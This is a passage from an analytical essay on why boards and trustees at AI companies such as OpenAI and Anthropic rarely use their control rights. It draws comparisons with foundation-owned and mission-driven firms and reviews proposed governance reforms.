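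The least certain assumption in the table is that staff with less stock are less likely to leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* supports this by arguing that people on plain salaries prefer a stable employer to a risky one with huge potential profits. But stock also ties people to a company, and an employee without any has none to lose by joining a rival. Less stock would therefore give staff less reason to threaten to leave, but it would also make leaving easier. Cash bonuses that employees earn by staying through a change of leadership might work better.

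### What directors know and how they think

Fear of a walkout doesn't explain every case in which control rights went unused. At Anthropic, the trustees' board seats stayed unfilled for months, although nobody is known to have threatened to leave if the trustees filled them.

Directors sometimes fail to act because they lack information. Gadinis observes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did, and that companies often choose to suppress a failure instead of disclosing it. Part-time directors are closer to outsiders in what they know. A chief executive also has more reason to keep things from a board that he or she expects to judge strictly, while a friendly board may be told more but do less about it.

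A shared outlook explains the delay better than a lack of information from managers, since the trustees could see for themselves that a seat was empty. People who trust the managers see no hurry in appointing someone to check them. The delay could also have come from ordinary slowness or trouble finding a candidate.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, presume that whoever chose OpenAI's directors after the 2023 crisis expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the business's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", as Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Fried and Reiter add that these directors have another motive to protect profit, because they decide which causes receive the nonprofit's money and have less to give away when the business gives up profit.

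They also count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the four directors the trust had appointed as of April 2026. If they are right, a senior manager held one of the seats meant to check management.

In some cases the right itself may have been weaker than it looked. Under the pre-listing charter that Fried and Reiter read, certain board decisions could require approval from either the investors' director or at least 61% of all directors. The trust's majority of four directors out of seven was only 57%, so on those matters it could have blocked a proposal but not passed one alone. The charter left the list of these matters to a nonpublic agreement with investors, so outsiders could not tell how much this limited the majority's power.

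The attorneys general had a much better bargaining position in 2025 than OpenAI's board had in 2023. They did not depend on OpenAI's staff or computers, and they could wait, while OpenAI needed to restructure quickly. This was close to the reverse of the bargaining example, and it probably helps explain why they won concessions without suing.

### Boards that do too much

Most critics worry that people appointed to protect a mission will do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much if they choose their own successors and can override investors. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors can judge a manager by profit, but a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to tie reliable incentives to it. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

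The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board whose independent directors could overrule the parent company to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever then faced counter-boycotts and lawsuits, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' decision led to the sales they had objected to.

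Fried and Reiter count OpenAI in 2023 as the second case of double trouble, because the board put investors at risk and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. This case is less convincing because it depends on the directors having acted partly for safety, which WilmerHale did not find, and because nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe as a result. The comparison covers only three companies, including Anthropic. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The argument still helps to explain restraint, since a director who has watched both episodes has good reason to hesitate before using a drastic power.

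Competition is another reason not to use control rights. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, companies without them will rush to take whatever business the guardians turn down. A director who expects a rival to release a similar model next month does little for the public by delaying their own company's model. Engineers might also take an abandoned project to a new employer. Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause better than a staff revolt or missing information does, because it is close to the reason Anthropic gave.

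### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind is a useful test of the claim that scarce talent decides these disputes. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of negotiations with DeepMind's leaders, who wanted a more independent legal structure because they thought no single company should control powerful AI.

DeepMind's researchers were hard to replace, as OpenAI's were. But Google owned the company and paid for its research, and DeepMind's leaders had no legal control that Google needed to bargain for. The OpenAI nonprofit was in a stronger position in 2025 because it already held control. The comparison is at most weak evidence that legal rights can matter even when employees are valuable, because the public record doesn't show how hard DeepMind's leaders pushed or whether any of them threatened to resign.

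Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. Because Musk controlled the company, its legal commitment to a public benefit could last only as long as he wanted to keep it.

SpaceX later absorbed xAI, and Gadinis contrasts the prospectus SpaceX filed in June 2026 with Anthropic's. SpaceX's prospectus described chatbot settings named "Spicy" and "Unhinged" as ways to give users more flexibility and control, which Gadinis connects to xAI's reliance on advertising. xAI's loss of PBC status may have played no part, since a PBC's directors could have approved the same settings.

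### Companies that foundations control

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, seems to offer a more hopeful precedent. It is publicly traded and has been very successful, and a foundation chooses most of its directors. The foundation also uses its power. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after the foundation demanded bigger changes to the board than they had proposed.

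Fried and Reiter argue that this precedent should not reassure OpenAI's investors. The foundation's stated aims are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, Danish diabetes hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian work. Almost all of these aims depend on steady profits, whereas the OpenAI nonprofit's purpose may require it to stop a profitable product. The 2025 change of directors fits their argument, because the foundation wanted a board that would improve the business.

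Scholars disagree about what kind of owner the OpenAI nonprofit is. Fried and Reiter use a distinction they credit to Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, in which a charity controls an "income-generating" company for its money and a "socially oriented" company for what the company does. They classify OpenAI as socially oriented. Eldar and Ørberg say in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* that since the restructuring OpenAI functions mainly as an income-generating company that can fund charity. Fried and Reiter's view fits the legal documents better, since those put the mission first on safety. But if the nonprofit gives away billions and never overrules the business, Eldar and Ørberg's view will fit its behavior better.

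The best-known research on such companies is by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Earlier work had found these companies about as profitable as ordinary ones, which is surprising when the owner has no personal stake. To find out why, they compared foundation-owned companies with each other, using a combined measure of "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the company's managers. Companies with greater distance had better financial results.

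This is limited support for separate boards. The study shows a correlation in a small country with long experience of foundations and its own law for them, and better-run companies may be more likely to adopt a clear separation. Above all, the researchers measured financial performance, not whether a foundation would give up profit for the public, which is what OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust are supposed to be able to do.

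*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the same research to Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms. Foundations seem to do well when their directors think of themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. Short terms make it harder for managers to win over the trustees, but also make the trustees unlikely to develop an owner's attachment.

### Could successful restraint be invisible?

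A reasonable objection is that outsiders see only the failures. The best evidence for this is Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever and the independent directors settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. Anyone who looked only at the public disputes would have missed how the arrangement worked for nearly all of its existence. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees may also be settling conflicts privately.

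But if a board has 20 disputes with managers and settles 19 of them privately, those 19 may have ended with the company acting more cautiously or with the board giving in. Gadinis's examples suggest that companies have more reason to hide failures than successes. A company that delays a product for safety can also publicize the delay, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

Deterrence is harder to rule out, since a power that works perfectly as a threat is never used. But it works only if managers expect the directors to find out, to be able to act, and to prefer acting to backing down. From May to October 2026, Anthropic's trust did not have enough directors in office to win an ordinary vote alone, so its threat was probably weak in those months. OpenAI's managers had seen a dismissal reversed within five days, which may have weakened the threat of another. Deterrence is more plausible for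 the safety committee's power to halt a release, which has been in force throughout and does not require dismissing anyone.

Fried and Reiter expected the stockholders' power to override Anthropic's trust, which they call a "kill switch", to discourage directors from crossing investors. They thought investors would hesitate to use it when humanity was at risk, for fear of public criticism or government intervention, so directors could act in an obvious emergency with less risk of being overridden. Earlier caution is more likely to be overridden, because a delay often looks unreasonable until the evidence of danger is clear. Since the listing, founders and employees together seem to hold the main power to overrule the trustees, so fear of public criticism may restrain them less than it would an outside investor.

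### Proposed repairs

Some proposals would change superstakeholders' incentives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over three years, and fewer if it does not. A board that has already drifted could set easy goals, so an outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be a better judge. Some risks might also take much longer than three years to appear, but few recruits would wait ten years for their shares.

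The same chapter discusses two unusual kinds of debt. The company does not have to repay the first kind if it meets its social goals. The second pays low interest but gives lenders shares if the founders abandon the mission. Abandoning the mission would then cost existing shareholders money, and the company could pay staff with the borrowed cash instead of stock. The obstacle is finding enough lenders who would accept these terms. Anthropic can now sell securities to the general public, which private startups could not, but it needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and these bonds could probably supply only a small part of that.

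Publishing the governing agreements is easier, and Anthropic has partly done it by filing its trust agreement. Publication lets outsiders correct their views, whether they were too critical or too trusting. Stein-Perlman, for example, softened his criticism after reading the certificate of incorporation. Companies should publish side agreements too, since one of these could have contained the limits on what a four-to-three majority could do. Publication helps little if the trustees don't want to act.

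Separate boards would address directors' shared outlook more directly. Gatti reports that Tallarita wants AI companies to choose directors with more varied views and greater "cognitive distance" than usual, and to reward those who put in the time and argue. OpenAI could start by having fewer people serve on both of its boards. But more distant directors know less, and Fried and Reiter warn that people who sit only on the business's board may feel less attached to the nonprofit's mission than those who serve on both. It would therefore be safer to have more directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, with the full access to the business's information that Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano already have as observers.

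Those directors would also need staff of their own. If OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees hired 50 specialists at $1 million each, they would cost less per year than seven hours of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The specialists should report to the directors or trustees, and only the directors or trustees should be able to dismiss them. According to Gadinis, Anthropic is working to develop an evaluator. If its contract depended on managers, the evaluator would be as dependent on them as the employees it was checking. Sharma proposes testing any such arrangement by whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

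Independent staff can tell a board what is happening, but they can't prevent a walkout or make a timid director act. Outside enforcement could help with timid directors. An essay in Fortune (2026) proposes a "social business judgment standard", under which courts would examine whether a company's leaders used a process suited to the stakes when they made a dangerous decision. Judges already examine how boards sell companies, and they would not have to decide whether a model was safe. However, someone would still need the right to sue, and a careful lawyer could produce a record of thorough deliberation even if the outcome was decided before the meeting.

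Attorneys general can already act to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, means or political influence to do so. Officials may also have other goals. In 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and uses the income to support a school, planned to sell its controlling stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. Protecting the town may have been right, but the trust's beneficiaries were the children at the school. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that, after adjusting for the wider market, the plan had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% and its cancellation had lowered the price by nearly 12%.

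Enforcement also has to start at the right moment. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's new structure "generates real friction but fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract LexBlog reproduces. One possible example is that the MOU requires the nonprofit to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to move a headquarters out of the state, but sets no such notice period for releasing a model with critical hacking abilities.

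Tallarita and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* both end by looking to government, and the bargaining example suggests a reason beyond the size of the risk. If every developer had to meet the same safety requirements, staff who objected to a delay would have fewer employers to turn to that could release the model sooner. Directors would have less reason to think a rival would make their caution pointless. Public rules could therefore make a board's existing powers easier to use, at least when competitors are subject to the same law.
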